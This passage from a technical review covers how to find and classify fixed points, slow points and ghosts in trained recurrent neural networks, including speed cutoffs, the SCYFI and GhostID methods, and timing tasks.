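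The formula is too strict near an attractor. A state displaced by 0.05 from an attractor, along a direction with eigenvalue −1, has a speed of 0.05, so its q is 0.00125, more than 200 times the threshold. But it can never drift further than 0.05 along that direction, because it slows down as it approaches the attractor. At a saddle, q is exactly zero, but even the smallest displacement along the unstable direction grows.

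A speed threshold is useful for a first selection of candidate fixed points. A more direct test is to start the network at each candidate, run it for the length of a trial with the task's input, and measure how far the state and output move.

### How q at a ghost depends on the delay

At a ghost, the passage time is T = π/√(γβ), where γ is the minimum speed. Solving for γ and inserting the result in q = ½γ² gives

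q = π⁴/(2β²T⁴).

So q is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the delay. A ghost that holds the state ten times as long has a q 10,000 times smaller. With β = 1, a delay of 30 time units corresponds to q = 6 × 10⁻⁵, and a delay of 300 to q = 6 × 10⁻⁹.

The table applies five cutoffs to Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example, for which q = a²/4 and the passage time is about 2π/√a. None of the systems in the table has a fixed point. The last five columns give the label each cutoff would assign to the ghost.

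| a | Passage time | q | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 0.0225 | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed |
| 0.003 | 115 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | fixed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed | not fixed |
| 0.00003 | 1,147 | 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | fixed | fixed | fixed | not fixed | not fixed |
| 0.0000003 | 11,471 | 2.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |

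Any cutoff labels every ghost with a long enough delay as fixed. With β = 1, the delay must exceed about 26 time units for a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, 264 for 10⁻⁸ and 2,640 for 10⁻¹².

Using a strict cutoff as a filter causes a different error. A ghost that produces a delay of 30 time units has a q of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so a filter at 10⁻⁸ removes it along with the failed searches, even if it is the mechanism the network uses. It is safer to keep every state at which the search converged, together with its q, and classify them afterwards. A single threshold can't establish both that a candidate is slow enough for the task and that an exact fixed point exists there. Establishing the latter requires further evidence, such as the eigenvalues and whether q keeps falling when the search continues.

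### Why cutoffs do not transfer between papers

The same cutoff can stand for very different speeds in two papers, partly because authors define q differently. Some leave out the factor ½, and some divide by the number of units N.

Many networks also run in discrete steps, with an update rule x(t+1) = f(x(t)). For these networks, the change per step, f(x) − x, replaces F. If the rule approximates a differential equation with time constant τ in steps of Δt, the change per step is (Δt/τ)F, so q is multiplied by (Δt/τ)². Measuring time in seconds instead of time constants also rescales q, because it divides F by τ and q by τ².

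Even with the same definition of q, how strict a cutoff is depends on the size of the network. If every unit changes at the same rate, q is proportional to the number of units, N, so a cutoff taken from a small network requires slower units in a large one.

The table starts from a state with q = 10⁻¹⁰ in a network of 100 units, where q = ½|F|² and time is measured in time constants.

| Change | Factor | New value |
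|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ½ | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Use the mean square over units, without the ½ | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Measure the change per step, Δt/τ = 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Measure the change per step, Δt/τ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Measure time in seconds, τ = 10 ms | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Use 1,000 units, each changing at the same rate | 10 | 10⁻⁹ |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, the value for the same motion of the same network differs by a factor of 100 million.

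Numerical precision sets a floor below which q means little. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so an activity of order 1 carries an error of about 10⁻⁷. If every unit has an error of that size, q cannot reliably fall below roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ with 100 units or 5 × 10⁻¹² with 1,000, so a cutoff of 10⁻¹² may be out of reach for a large network. In double precision, the floor for 100 units is around 10⁻³⁰. The two points with q near 10⁻²¹ in the moving-average network are well above it, so rounding in F does not explain why the search got no lower. Sussillo and Barak suggest that the cause is the shape of q, which is so flat along the surface that an optimiser can make little progress there.

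### Cutoffs in published work

Much of this work uses Golub and Sussillo's FixedPointFinder or code modelled on it. The version in rnntoolkit, a PyTorch package, defaults to single precision, at most 5,000 iterations, a tolerance of 10⁻¹² for q, and a tolerance of 10⁻²⁰ for the change in q between iterations (multiplied by the learning rate). The search ends when every starting state has met one of the two tolerances or the iterations run out. The code then removes duplicates and states far from the starting ones, but it does not check q again, so the list it returns as unique fixed points can include ghosts and states from unfinished searches.

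Removing duplicates can also hide a bifurcation. By default, the code treats states less than 0.001 apart as the same point. In dx/dt = r + x², the attractor and the repeller are 2√|r| apart, so only one would remain in the list once |r| is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

canns, a package that offers a similar search for models written with the BrainPy library, has the same two tolerances and adds a final threshold for q of 10⁻⁸. BrainPy has a search tool of its own, which excludes points above a threshold and accepts either a continuous derivative or a discrete update. A user who switches between the two has to convert the threshold as well.

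Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) give one of the better-supported published cutoffs in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained networks to judge whether a review is positive or negative, defined q as the mean squared change per unit over one time step (one word) with zero input, and accepted states with q below 10⁻⁸. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network, spread along a curve. At the cutoff, a typical unit changes by 0.0001 per word, or about 0.018 over an average review of 175 words if the speed stays constant. The cutoff is therefore reasonable for the task, and they report similar results with other values.

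In a companion paper, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) count a point as fixed if it is very slow on the time scale of the task, but they give no numerical cutoff in the main text. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks and compared the arrangement of fixed points across network designs. For the task of remembering three binary values, the comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the fewer than 10% of networks whose number differed from the most common one. The number of fixed points can depend on the cutoff, so a different cutoff might have removed different networks.

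Driscoll and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks that each performed 15 tasks. They accepted points with q between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³, choosing the value case by case to bring out the relevant dynamics. They measured q per step, with Δt/τ = 0.2, so at the upper end the state moves by about 0.045 per step, or 0.45 in ten steps at constant speed. Such a point can still help to describe the local flow, but it would be a poor candidate for a memory unless the speed is lower nearby. Because the range covers a factor of a million in speed, readers need the value of q for each figure to know what its points represent.

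Some analysts use no absolute cutoff. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) took 1,000 random states from each of two memory periods, obtained about 1,000 slow points for each period and kept the slowest 100 for eigenvalue analysis. This rule always yields 100 points, even if the network has no slow region. The study also averaged the energy over all the slow points, which partly guards against this problem because the average would be high in a network without slow regions.

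*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) started from 500 states, took 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the squared change in state per update, with a step size of 0.1, and plotted the end states as slow points. Whether 1,000 steps are enough depends on the direction. If one network update changes a small displacement from a fixed point by a fraction μ of its length, each descent step shrinks that displacement by a fraction of about 0.2μ². After 1,000 steps, about 14% of the displacement remains for μ = 0.1, but about 98% remains for μ = 0.01. The search hardly moves in very slow directions, so one weakly attracting fixed point could look like a line of slow points in the plot.

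Two studies from 2026 use strict cutoffs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) accepts a fixed point when the squared change per step is below 10⁻¹⁰. Each unit has its own ratio of time step to time constant, so no single factor converts this cutoff to a value of ½|F|². If every ratio were 0.1, it would correspond to ½|F|² = 5 × 10⁻⁹, and if every ratio were 0.01, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. *JEDI* (2026) used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for a model of recordings from the motor cortex. It calls these speed tolerances, although it minimises a squared speed. If they were limits on the speed itself, the limits on squared speed would be 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸.

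| Work | Quantity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, moving average | ½\|F\|² | 10⁻⁴ for the surface, 10⁻¹⁰ for linear systems; two fixed points at about 10⁻²¹ |
| rnntoolkit, defaults | ½ squared change per step | search stops at 10⁻¹², no later filter on q |
| canns, defaults | ½ squared change per step | search stops at 10⁻¹², final threshold 10⁻⁸ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, sentiment | mean squared change per unit and step | 10⁻⁸ |
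| Maheswaranathan and colleagues, universality | change per step | "very slow" for the task |
| Driscoll and colleagues | ½ squared change per step | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, case by case |
| *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* | squared change per step | none; end state after 1,000 descent steps |
| *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* | energy | slowest 100 of about 1,000 |
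| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | squared change per step | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *JEDI* | squared change per step | 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹ |

### Solving for fixed points in ReLU networks

For networks of rectified linear units, an analyst can find fixed points without a speed threshold. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, developed such a method for networks of the form

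z(t) = A z(t−1) + W max(0, z(t−1)) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W contains the connections between units and h is a constant. Each unit is either on (z_i > 0) or off. Once the analyst fixes which units are on, the network is linear. If D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, a fixed point must satisfy

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ h,

where I is the identity matrix. The analyst then compares the signs of z* with D. If they agree, z* is a true fixed point. If they disagree, z* lies outside the region in which the linear equation holds, and Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual.

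A network with M units has 2^M such regions, or about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. The SCYFI algorithm instead starts in a random region and solves the equation there. If the solution is virtual, it moves to the region where the solution lies and solves again. After a set number of attempts, it restarts from another random region.

SCYFI works much better than one would expect from the number of regions. When Eisenmann and colleagues built networks around a known fixed point, the number of regions it had to visit generally grew as a power of M or more slowly, though this depended on the network's eigenvalues. They proved that SCYFI converges in at most linear time under conditions for which the norms of A and W add up to less than 1. For other networks, its good performance has been observed but not proved in general.

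The same approach finds cycles, in which the network repeats a sequence of k states. Minimising q misses these because the state keeps moving. One network, trained on the membrane voltage of a rodent neuron, had about a million regions. In it, SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

The method has no arbitrary cutoff, but it can miss fixed points if there are too few random restarts, and the analyst can't tell from the output whether any are missing. The formula also fails if I − A − WD has no inverse. Eisenmann and colleagues note that the network is then at a bifurcation or has a continuous set of fixed points, such as a perfect line or plane attractor. Trained networks more often have imperfect versions of these, where the inverse exists but the solution is very sensitive to small errors and may lie far from the slow region. For a ReLU network with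 a surface like that of the moving-average network, an exact search could return a couple of isolated fixed points without revealing the surface.

The method cannot find a ghost because a ghost contains no fixed point. Consider a single ReLU unit with the equation dx/dt = −x + 2 max(0, x) + r, where r = 0.01. With the unit on, the fixed-point equation is x + 0.01 = 0, which gives x = −0.01, where the unit is off. With the unit off, the equation is −x + 0.01 = 0, which gives x = 0.01, where the unit is on. Both solutions are virtual, and a search that follows them will alternate between the two regions until it reaches its iteration limit.

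Those rejected solutions can still indicate where the state moves slowly. Within a region the motion is F(x) = J(x − z*), even if z* lies outside the region, so the speed at any point in the region is at most the norm of J times the distance to z*. If a virtual solution lies just across the border of its region, the state moves slowly near that border. An analyst looking for slow passages in a ReLU network could keep these solutions as candidates and measure the passage time by running the network.

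### What to report with a threshold

An analyst who reports fixed or slow points should show the distribution of q on a logarithmic scale for all the states the search returned, including those above the cutoff. If some values cluster near the numerical floor and the rest lie many orders of magnitude higher, any cutoff in the gap gives the same list of fixed points. If the values are spread evenly, the number of fixed points depends on the cutoff and means little by itself.

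A report of the cutoff should include the exact formula for q, the number of units in the network, the time constant, the step size and the numerical precision. It helps to give the drift that the cutoff allows over one trial, so that readers can compare it with the accuracy the task requires. The report should also state why each search ended, because a converged minimum can have the same q as a state where the optimiser ran out of iterations.

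Finally, the analyst should repeat the main analysis with cutoffs perhaps a hundred times larger and smaller, and report which conclusions change. In the moving-average network, a cutoff of 10⁻²⁰ leaves two fixed points, while at 10⁻¹⁰ Sussillo and Barak could collect 2,000 slow points from the surface. Both results are correct, but only the slow points show how the network remembers two numbers for 30 seconds.

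## Telling ghosts from saddles, slow manifolds and failed searches

A low value of q shows that the state moves slowly at a point, but not why. The cause could be a ghost, a saddle or a slow manifold, which is a line or surface of states along which the network drifts slowly and to which it returns quickly. The search may also have stopped before it reached a fixed point. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a definition of a ghost, and the two most useful definitions classify some cases differently.

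### Two definitions

Dinc and colleagues define a ghost by the motion around a single point, with the network's weights fixed. The point must be a slow point in the strict sense (a non-zero local minimum of q), and every direction except that of F must be stable. The definition doesn't involve a bifurcation, so the Jacobian and the second derivatives of q are enough to check whether a point is a ghost.

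Koch and Nandan start from the bifurcation. In their terminology, a saddle-node of type j,k is a fixed point whose Jacobian has j zero eigenvalues with independent eigenvectors, k eigenvalues with positive real parts, and negative real parts for the rest. (They also require quadratic terms along the zero directions, and parameters that can remove the fixed point.) A system has a ghost at x_g if three conditions hold:

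1. Within a small closed region, q has its minimum at x_g and is above zero there.
2. Every trajectory in the region eventually leaves it.
3. A saddle-node of type j,k exists at other parameter values, and x_g moves to it as the parameters approach those values.

That saddle-node is the ghost's parent. The number j is the dimension of the ghost, and the ghost is attracting if k = 0.

One of their examples shows where the definitions part:

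dx/dt = μ₁ + x², dy/dt = μ₂ + y², with μ₂ = 0.05.

At μ₁ = −1, q has two minima, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and is above zero at both. The left minimum has an eigenvalue of −2 in the x direction and is a ghost under both definitions. The right one has an eigenvalue of +2 in that direction. Koch and Nandan count it as a non-attracting ghost, but Dinc and colleagues count it only as a slow point. As μ₁ rises to zero, the two minima merge at the origin. For positive μ₁ there is a single minimum, where both eigenvalues are zero. Koch and Nandan call it a two-dimensional ghost. Dinc and colleagues again count it only as a slow point, because the direction perpendicular to F is not stable.

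The same disagreement can arise in trained networks. Dinc and colleagues trained a network of 100 units to report whether two cues, separated by a delay, were the same. Partway through training, the network had a speed minimum that they classed as a slow point because slow points, unlike ghosts, can have positive eigenvalues. Under Koch and Nandan's definition, it would be a non-attracting ghost if it had a parent. For an analyst explaining a delay, the eigenvalues matter more than the name, because a positive one lets most trajectories leave early.

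### How near the parent has to be

Koch and Nandan set no maximum distance between a ghost and its parent, and the distance depends on which parameters the analyst allows to vary. If x* is a non-zero minimum of q with speed γ, and v is the unit vector along F(x*), we can add a constant input −cv to the network equation. The Jacobian doesn't change, and F(x*) still points along v, so x* remains a minimum while its speed falls to γ − c. At c = γ it becomes a fixed point with a zero eigenvalue. If no other eigenvalue has a zero real part and the minimum is non-degenerate, this fixed point is a saddle-node.

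If every constant input counts as a parameter, almost any minimum of speed can therefore be traced to a bifurcation. The claim that a region is a ghost is more informative if it specifies the parameter and how far that parameter would have to change to reach the bifurcation.

Koch and Nandan's third condition is also too strict if taken literally. It requires the parent to be closer in parameter space than any other saddle-node, which would rule out most of the ghosts in a system whose ghosts come from several bifurcations, including one of their own examples. Presumably they mean the closest saddle-node that x_g can reach.

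A ghost can form without the parameters crossing the bifurcation, so the absence of a bifurcation during training is not evidence against a ghost. For example, the one-unit network dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + I has a saddle-node at I = 0.533. As I falls from 1 to 0.55, the network keeps a single fixed point, but the speed at the slowest point drops from 0.467 to 0.017 and the predicted passage time rises from about 5 to 28. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-one network to delay its output and found one fixed point in the range they examined after every training epoch, even as the ghost formed.

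### The GhostID algorithm

Searching the whole parameter space for a parent is impractical, so Koch and Nandan's GhostID algorithm looks for a pattern in the eigenvalues instead. Its inputs are a simulated trajectory, the equation with its parameter values, and the time step.

GhostID computes q along the trajectory and finds its local minima. Around each minimum, it takes the stretch of trajectory within a set radius, 0.05 by default, and checks that the state leaves this neighborhood. It then calculates the Jacobian's eigenvalues along the stretch. If the real part of at least one eigenvalue rises from negative to positive, GhostID reports a ghost and gives the number of such eigenvalues as the ghost's dimension.

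For dx/dt = r + x², the only eigenvalue is 2x. At r = 0.01, a state coming from the left moves slowest at x = 0. It takes about 9 time units to go from −0.05 to 0.05, while the eigenvalue rises from −0.1 to 0.1. This is a one-dimensional ghost. At r = −0.01, there is an attractor at −0.1 and a repeller at 0.1. If a state moves right from the repeller, its eigenvalue stays above 0.2. If it starts just to the left of the repeller, it crosses x = 0, but its eigenvalue goes from positive to negative, and it approaches the attractor and stays there.

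Koch and Nandan conjecture that every ghost has such a crossing along each of its slow directions, but could not prove it. For a one-dimensional ghost close to its parent, the proof is short. At the minimum of q, vᵀJ = 0, so one eigenvalue is exactly zero. At a distance κ along the slow channel, this eigenvalue is 2βκ to first order, where β is the curvature coefficient from the passage-time calculation. Since β is positive, the eigenvalue rises in the direction of motion. This argument is not enough when there are two or more slow directions.

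Even if true, the conjecture that ghosts have crossings would also not rule out false positives. GhostID infers a ghost from a crossing, and Koch and Nandan acknowledge that other mechanisms might produce crossings.

### Validation on known systems

Koch and Nandan tested GhostID on models where they knew the cause of the slow motion. In a model of corals competing with algae, the trajectory slowed down twice. It first slowed as it passed a saddle, where no eigenvalue crossed zero, and GhostID rejected the candidate. During the second slowdown, one eigenvalue rose through zero, and GhostID correctly reported a ghost. After the state settled at a stable point, numerical noise in q produced more minima, which Koch and Nandan excluded by requiring each slow stretch to last at least 50 time steps.

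In a predator-prey model, the populations oscillate and pass close to two saddles in every cycle. GhostID reported no ghost at either. Koch and Nandan prove that GhostID won't report a ghost at a saddle with no zero eigenvalue if the radius is small enough, because eigenvalues vary continuously and so keep their signs near the saddle. The proof doesn't establish how small the radius has to be.

In the FitzHugh-Nagumo model of a neuron, slow motion has a different cause. The voltage u changes quickly and the recovery variable a hundred times more slowly, so the state drifts along a slow manifold and then jumps. GhostID again reported no ghost. A search that minimises q would find none either, because the determinant of the Jacobian, with the settings used, is 0.01(0.5 + 1.5u²), which is never zero. The gradient of q, JᵀF, can therefore vanish only where F does, so q has no minimum above zero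 in the state space, although it has minima along the trajectory in the slow stretches.

The radius also matters in this model. On each slow branch, the state moves most slowly roughly 0.3 from the fold where it jumps, and the eigenvalues have positive real parts beyond the fold. A radius of 0.35 would reach past the fold, so GhostID could misclassify the approach to the jump as a ghost.

GhostID also found the known ghosts in three other models and rejected a cycle of saddles and several other systems with separate fast and slow variables. All these models have two or three variables. The tests show that the method works in clear cases, but they don't measure its error rate on large networks. An optional, more sensitive setting accepts eigenvalues that stay near zero and change steadily without crossing zero. In one model with fast and slow variables, this setting produced a false positive.

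### Using GhostID on a trained network

None of Koch and Nandan's examples is a trained network. The largest is a simulated network of 12 genes with random connections. *Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) describes a decoder in which a control signal turns an attractor into a ghost so that the state can move on. The decoder's ghosts are part of its design, and detecting unknown ghosts is a different problem.

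In a network with hundreds of units, small changes in each unit can add up to the default radius of 0.05, because the radius is a distance in the full state space. For example, the state moves by 0.05 if 100 units each move by 0.005. Eigenvalue software may also return the eigenvalues in a different order at each time step, which can create a false crossing or hide a real one. PyGhostID, the package that contains GhostID, can match the eigenvalues from step to step, but this option is off by default. In a network with discrete updates, the relevant crossing occurs when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the update itself rises through 1.

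The theory assumes smooth equations, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. For example, the single ReLU unit dx/dt = r + |x| would pass the sign test because its eigenvalue jumps from −1 to +1, but its delay doesn't follow the square-root law.

Noise can push the state back and forth across the slowest point, so the eigenvalues no longer rise steadily. Koch and Nandan expect slow parameter changes to do little harm and faster ones to interfere. It is therefore best to apply GhostID to a noise-free run with a constant input, even if the task has noise and a changing input. GhostID also misses the ghosts of limit cycles, the isolated closed trajectories that a network repeats. When two limit cycles meet and vanish, the state still moves quickly around the place where they were, so its speed along the trajectory may not have a minimum.

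### Ghosts with several slow directions

Trajectories converge as they enter an attracting one-dimensional ghost, and they all leave in the same direction. In a two-dimensional ghost they converge and then spread out again, so the exit depends on where the state entered. In the system with μ₁ and μ₂ both positive, a state leaves along whichever coordinate gets through the slow region first.

Koch and Nandan found a two-dimensional ghost in a model of two identical neurons that excite each other. Below the firing threshold, the model has four fixed points, which all merge at the threshold and leave the ghost behind. When they gave the neurons different thresholds, they also found regions with one-dimensional ghosts. Ghosts were detectable over a large range of thresholds, but they caused long delays only close to the bifurcation.

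The dimension that GhostID reports can differ from the one in the definition. In a model of two interacting climate systems, the reported dimension rose from 1 to 2 when the first system's time constant reached about 1.5 times the second's. But changing a time constant only multiplies one equation by a constant, which doesn't move any fixed point or change the number of independent zero directions there, so the parent keeps its dimension. Koch and Nandan attribute the change to the altered flow, which takes the trajectory through regions with different eigenvalues. The reported dimension therefore depends on the trajectory as well as the ghost, which matters for networks whose units have different time constants.

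### Ghost channels and ghost cycles

Several ghosts can form a sequence, which Koch and colleagues call a ghost channel if every state that leaves one slow region flows into the next. If the last region leads back to the first, the sequence is a ghost cycle. They compared a ghost channel with a similar channel made of saddles, using 30 noisy runs from each of six starting points. The trajectories stayed closer together in the ghost channel, because noise near a saddle can push the state out in the wrong direction.

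Ghost cycles can arise near a saddle-node bifurcation on a closed loop. While fixed points exist on the loop, they stop the state from circulating. Once they disappear, the state circulates and slows down wherever a fixed point used to be. With a loose cutoff on q, an analyst could mistake such a cycle for a set of stable memories. A long run without new input would reveal the error, since the state would move from one supposed memory to the next.

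PyGhostID maps these sequences by linking two ghosts whenever a simulated trajectory visits one directly after the other. In the gene network, 300 trajectories revealed a cycle of three ghosts and several channels. This criterion is weaker than the definition of a channel, because a single trajectory is enough to create a link. An analyst who claims a trained network has a ghost channel should report what share of trajectories follow each link.

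### Following a ghost back to its parent

The most direct test for a ghost is to change a parameter in small steps, follow the minimum of q, and see whether it falls to zero and splits into two fixed points. Zheng and colleagues developed this approach for systems too large for methods that need the full Jacobian. They use gradient descent to find ghosts, defining a ghost as a non-zero cost-function minimum that emerges from a saddle-node bifurcation. For fixed points, the cost function is q.

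They also apply it to limit cycles, which GhostID can't handle. Here the search adjusts a whole closed loop x(s), with s running from 0 to 1, together with its period T, to minimise

½ ∫₀¹ |(1/T) dx/ds − F(x)|² ds.

The loss is zero if the loop is a true periodic trajectory. If two such trajectories have met and vanished, the search can still find the loop that fits the flow best.

In one test they looked for periodic solutions of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts, on a domain of length 39. One search stalled when the square root of the cost was about 10⁻⁴, well above the 10⁻¹² threshold for accepting a solution. Earlier work had counted such results as failures. When they shortened the domain to about 38.889, the cost reached zero and the loop found by the search became a periodic solution, at a saddle-node bifurcation. Many other apparent failures also turned out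 to be ghosts. But they warn that a non-zero minimum of the cost may not connect to any solution, so each one has to be checked separately.

The position of a ghost depends somewhat on the cost function. In Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example, multiplying the second squared component of F by a weight w moves the minimum to x₂ = ½ + a/(1 + w). The weight makes no difference at the bifurcation, where a = 0, and little difference close to it. In a trained network, changing the scale on which activity is measured can similarly shift a ghost.

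A ghost can also guide the state without delaying it much. In a simulation of a fluid heated from below, Zheng and colleagues saw a pattern closely resembling an equilibrium that had vanished at a lower heating strength. The flow slowed only slightly as it passed through this pattern, and its minimum speed was more than a hundred times higher than in a run just past the bifurcation.

### An order for the checks

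An analyst can run the cheapest checks first, with the noise off and the input constant.

Continuing the optimisation in double precision, while recording |JᵀF|/|F| as well as q, helps distinguish a ghost from an ordinary fixed point or an unfinished search. At a ghost, the ratio goes to zero while q settles above zero. Near an ordinary fixed point, q keeps falling, but the ratio can't drop below the smallest singular value of J, which is the least factor by which J stretches any vector. If neither q nor the ratio has settled, the search is unfinished.

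**One check is to run the network far beyond the trial length.** The runs should start at the candidate and at several states a small distance away, and last several times the predicted passage time, because a slow ghost will look stable in a shorter run. If that would take too long, one can go on to the remaining checks.

It helps to calculate the eigenvalues both at the candidate and along a trajectory that passes it. A single set can't separate a ghost from a slow manifold, because both have eigenvalues near zero.

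Varying the entry point can help distinguish a ghost from a saddle. States that start well upstream of a ghost take nearly the same time to pass it, whereas the delay at a saddle depends on how far the state is from the saddle's stable manifold. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for constructing this manifold in ReLU networks in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*. It starts from the stable eigenvectors at the saddle and extends the manifold backwards in time, one linear region after another. The algorithm assumes that each state has only one possible predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this property during training, but it may not hold in other networks.

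**One test is to vary a parameter or a constant input until fixed points appear.** The input −cv is a good first choice because it shows how far away a bifurcation lies. In the one-unit network at I = 0.55, γ is 0.0172, so lowering I by that amount reaches the bifurcation. Lowering it by another 0.001 produces an attractor and a repeller about 0.04 to either side of x = −0.88. Almost any minimum of speed would pass this test, so the analyst should compare γ with the size of the task's inputs, then repeat the test with a parameter that matters for the explanation, such as cue strength.

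The table gives the expected results. The row for ghosts assumes one slow direction and stability in all the others.

| Candidate | Refined search | Long run | Eigenvalues | Different entry points | Changed parameter or input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | q falls to the numerical floor | State stays, and returns after a small push | All negative | Nearby states all end at the point | Point shifts slightly and persists |
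| Saddle | q falls to the numerical floor | State leaves after a small push | At least one positive, no change of sign nearby | Delay grows logarithmically near the stable manifold | Point shifts slightly and persists |
| Ghost | q settles above zero, JᵀF goes to zero | State leaves without a push | One rises through zero along the path, the rest stay negative | Similar delay from anywhere well upstream, one exit | An attractor and a saddle appear together |
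| Slow manifold | End point depends on the start, q often falls very slowly | State drifts along the manifold and returns quickly if pushed off it | One or more near zero along the whole manifold, the rest negative | State stays for a while near where it entered | Fixed points may come and go while the manifold remains |
| Failed search | q or the position still changes, JᵀF is not zero | State moves off to some other structure | No consistent pattern | No consistent delay | Nothing to follow until the search converges |

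A region can fit two rows at once. Suppose a network has a ring-shaped slow manifold on which the angle κ drifts at the rate 0.001(1.2 + cos κ). The drift is slowest at κ = π, where the eigenvalue along the ring rises through zero, so there is a ghost there. But the fastest drift on the ring is only 0.0022, eleven times the slowest. The state spends about four fifths of each lap in the half of the ring around the ghost. It lingers there because of the ghost, but a whole lap takes about 9,500 time units because the entire ring is a slow manifold.

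## Checking whether a ghost times the response

A network's response may be delayed because its state passes a ghost, drifts along a slow manifold, or takes a longer path at ordinary speed. Finding a ghost therefore does not prove that it sets the delay. An analyst can test whether it does by slightly changing the speed at the ghost and comparing the new delay with the one the passage-time formula predicts.

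### The delayed-activation task

Dinc and colleagues study the delayed-activation task, which is about the simplest task that requires waiting. The network's output must be 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The network receives no input, so its own dynamics must determine when the output switches.

They first solve the task with the single equation dx/dt = r + x², starting the state at x = 0. The output is σ(c(x − θ)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, θ is a threshold and c sets how sharply the output switches. The solution is

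x(t) = √r tan(√r t),

which becomes infinite at t = π/(2√r). The state crosses any high threshold shortly before then, so the output switches at about the right moment if π/(2√r) = T, or

r = π²/(4T²).

For T = 100 this gives r = 0.000247. The state reaches only 0.016 after 50 time units and 0.099 after 90, but it passes 1 at about 99 and 10 at about 99.9. The exact threshold therefore has little effect on the delay.

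The factor of 4 arises because the state starts at the centre of the ghost and makes only half of the full passage. If it started far to the left, the same delay would require r = π²/T². Using the wrong formula makes the delay wrong by a factor of two.

### The trained rank-one network

Dinc and colleagues then trained a rank-one network of 100 units on the task, with a time constant τ of 10 ms and T = 100 ms. In their version of the network equation the tanh surrounds the recurrent input,

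τ dx/dt = −x + tanh(Wx + b),

where b is a list of constant biases and W_ij = m_i n_j. The single variable κ = Σ n_i x_i then follows

τ dκ/dt = −κ + Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ + b_i).

The output is σ(10(κ − 1)), so it switches when κ passes 1. Every unit starts at −0.3.

After training, the curve of the right-hand side against κ has a ghost, a dip that comes close to zero without touching it. The network also has one fixed point. There must be at least one because each tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the term −κ dominates when κ is large and positive or large and negative. The flow therefore points back towards the middle from both ends, and the curve must cross zero somewhere in between. In this network the crossing must lie above κ = 1, because the output does switch on and a state moving along a line can't get past a fixed point. The ghost delays the switch, and the fixed point then keeps the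 output at 1.

The weights determine how long the wait should be. The ghost lies at the value κ* where the slope of the flow is zero, which means that Σ n_i m_i (1 − tanh²(m_i κ* + b_i)) = 1. The minimum speed γ and the curvature coefficient β are

γ = −κ* + Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ* + b_i),

β = −Σ n_i m_i² tanh(m_i κ* + b_i) (1 − tanh²(m_i κ* + b_i)).

A state that starts at the ghost should take τπ/(2√r) to leave it, where r = γβ as before, so a delay of 100 ms requires γβ to be about 0.025. The real delay should differ somewhat from this formula, because the network need not start exactly at the ghost and its threshold is not far away. Dinc and colleagues don't print γ and β for the trained network, but their data and code are public, so anyone could make the comparison.

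Late in training, the curve around the ghost became sharper. The one-variable model can't reproduce this because its curvature is fixed. A larger β with the same delay means a smaller γ, so the state moves more slowly at the ghost and speeds up sooner after leaving it. The output then spends less time at intermediate values. For example, if the ghost lies 0.5 below the threshold and r is 0.0247, the output is between 0.27 and 0.73 while κ goes from 0.9 to 1.1. This takes about 7.5 ms if β = 1 and about 2 ms if β = 4.

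Networks without a limit on rank can mix mechanisms, so it is worth testing each type of trial separately. Dinc and colleagues trained one such network to report, after a delay, which of two cues it had received. For one cue, a ghost slowed the state, and for the other, the state took a curved path through state space. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* covers about 80,000 networks trained on this kind of task, some of which use limit cycles instead of slow points.

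### Reproducing an interval through slow points

A harder timing task is to measure the interval between two events and reproduce it later, when a cue arrives. Ramesan, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Critical organisation for complex temporal tasks in neural networks*, trained networks of only three units to do this. They searched for slow points by minimising q, also called the kinetic energy, and classified them by the largest eigenvalue. The trajectories passed through a set of slow points that appeared when the network was close to a saddle-node bifurcation. The researchers attribute these points to a ghost and report that the networks generalised over a range of intervals.

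This work appears to have been published only as a conference abstract. The abstract omits the number of networks, the range of intervals and the size of the error, so the result is promising but not yet a basis for further work.

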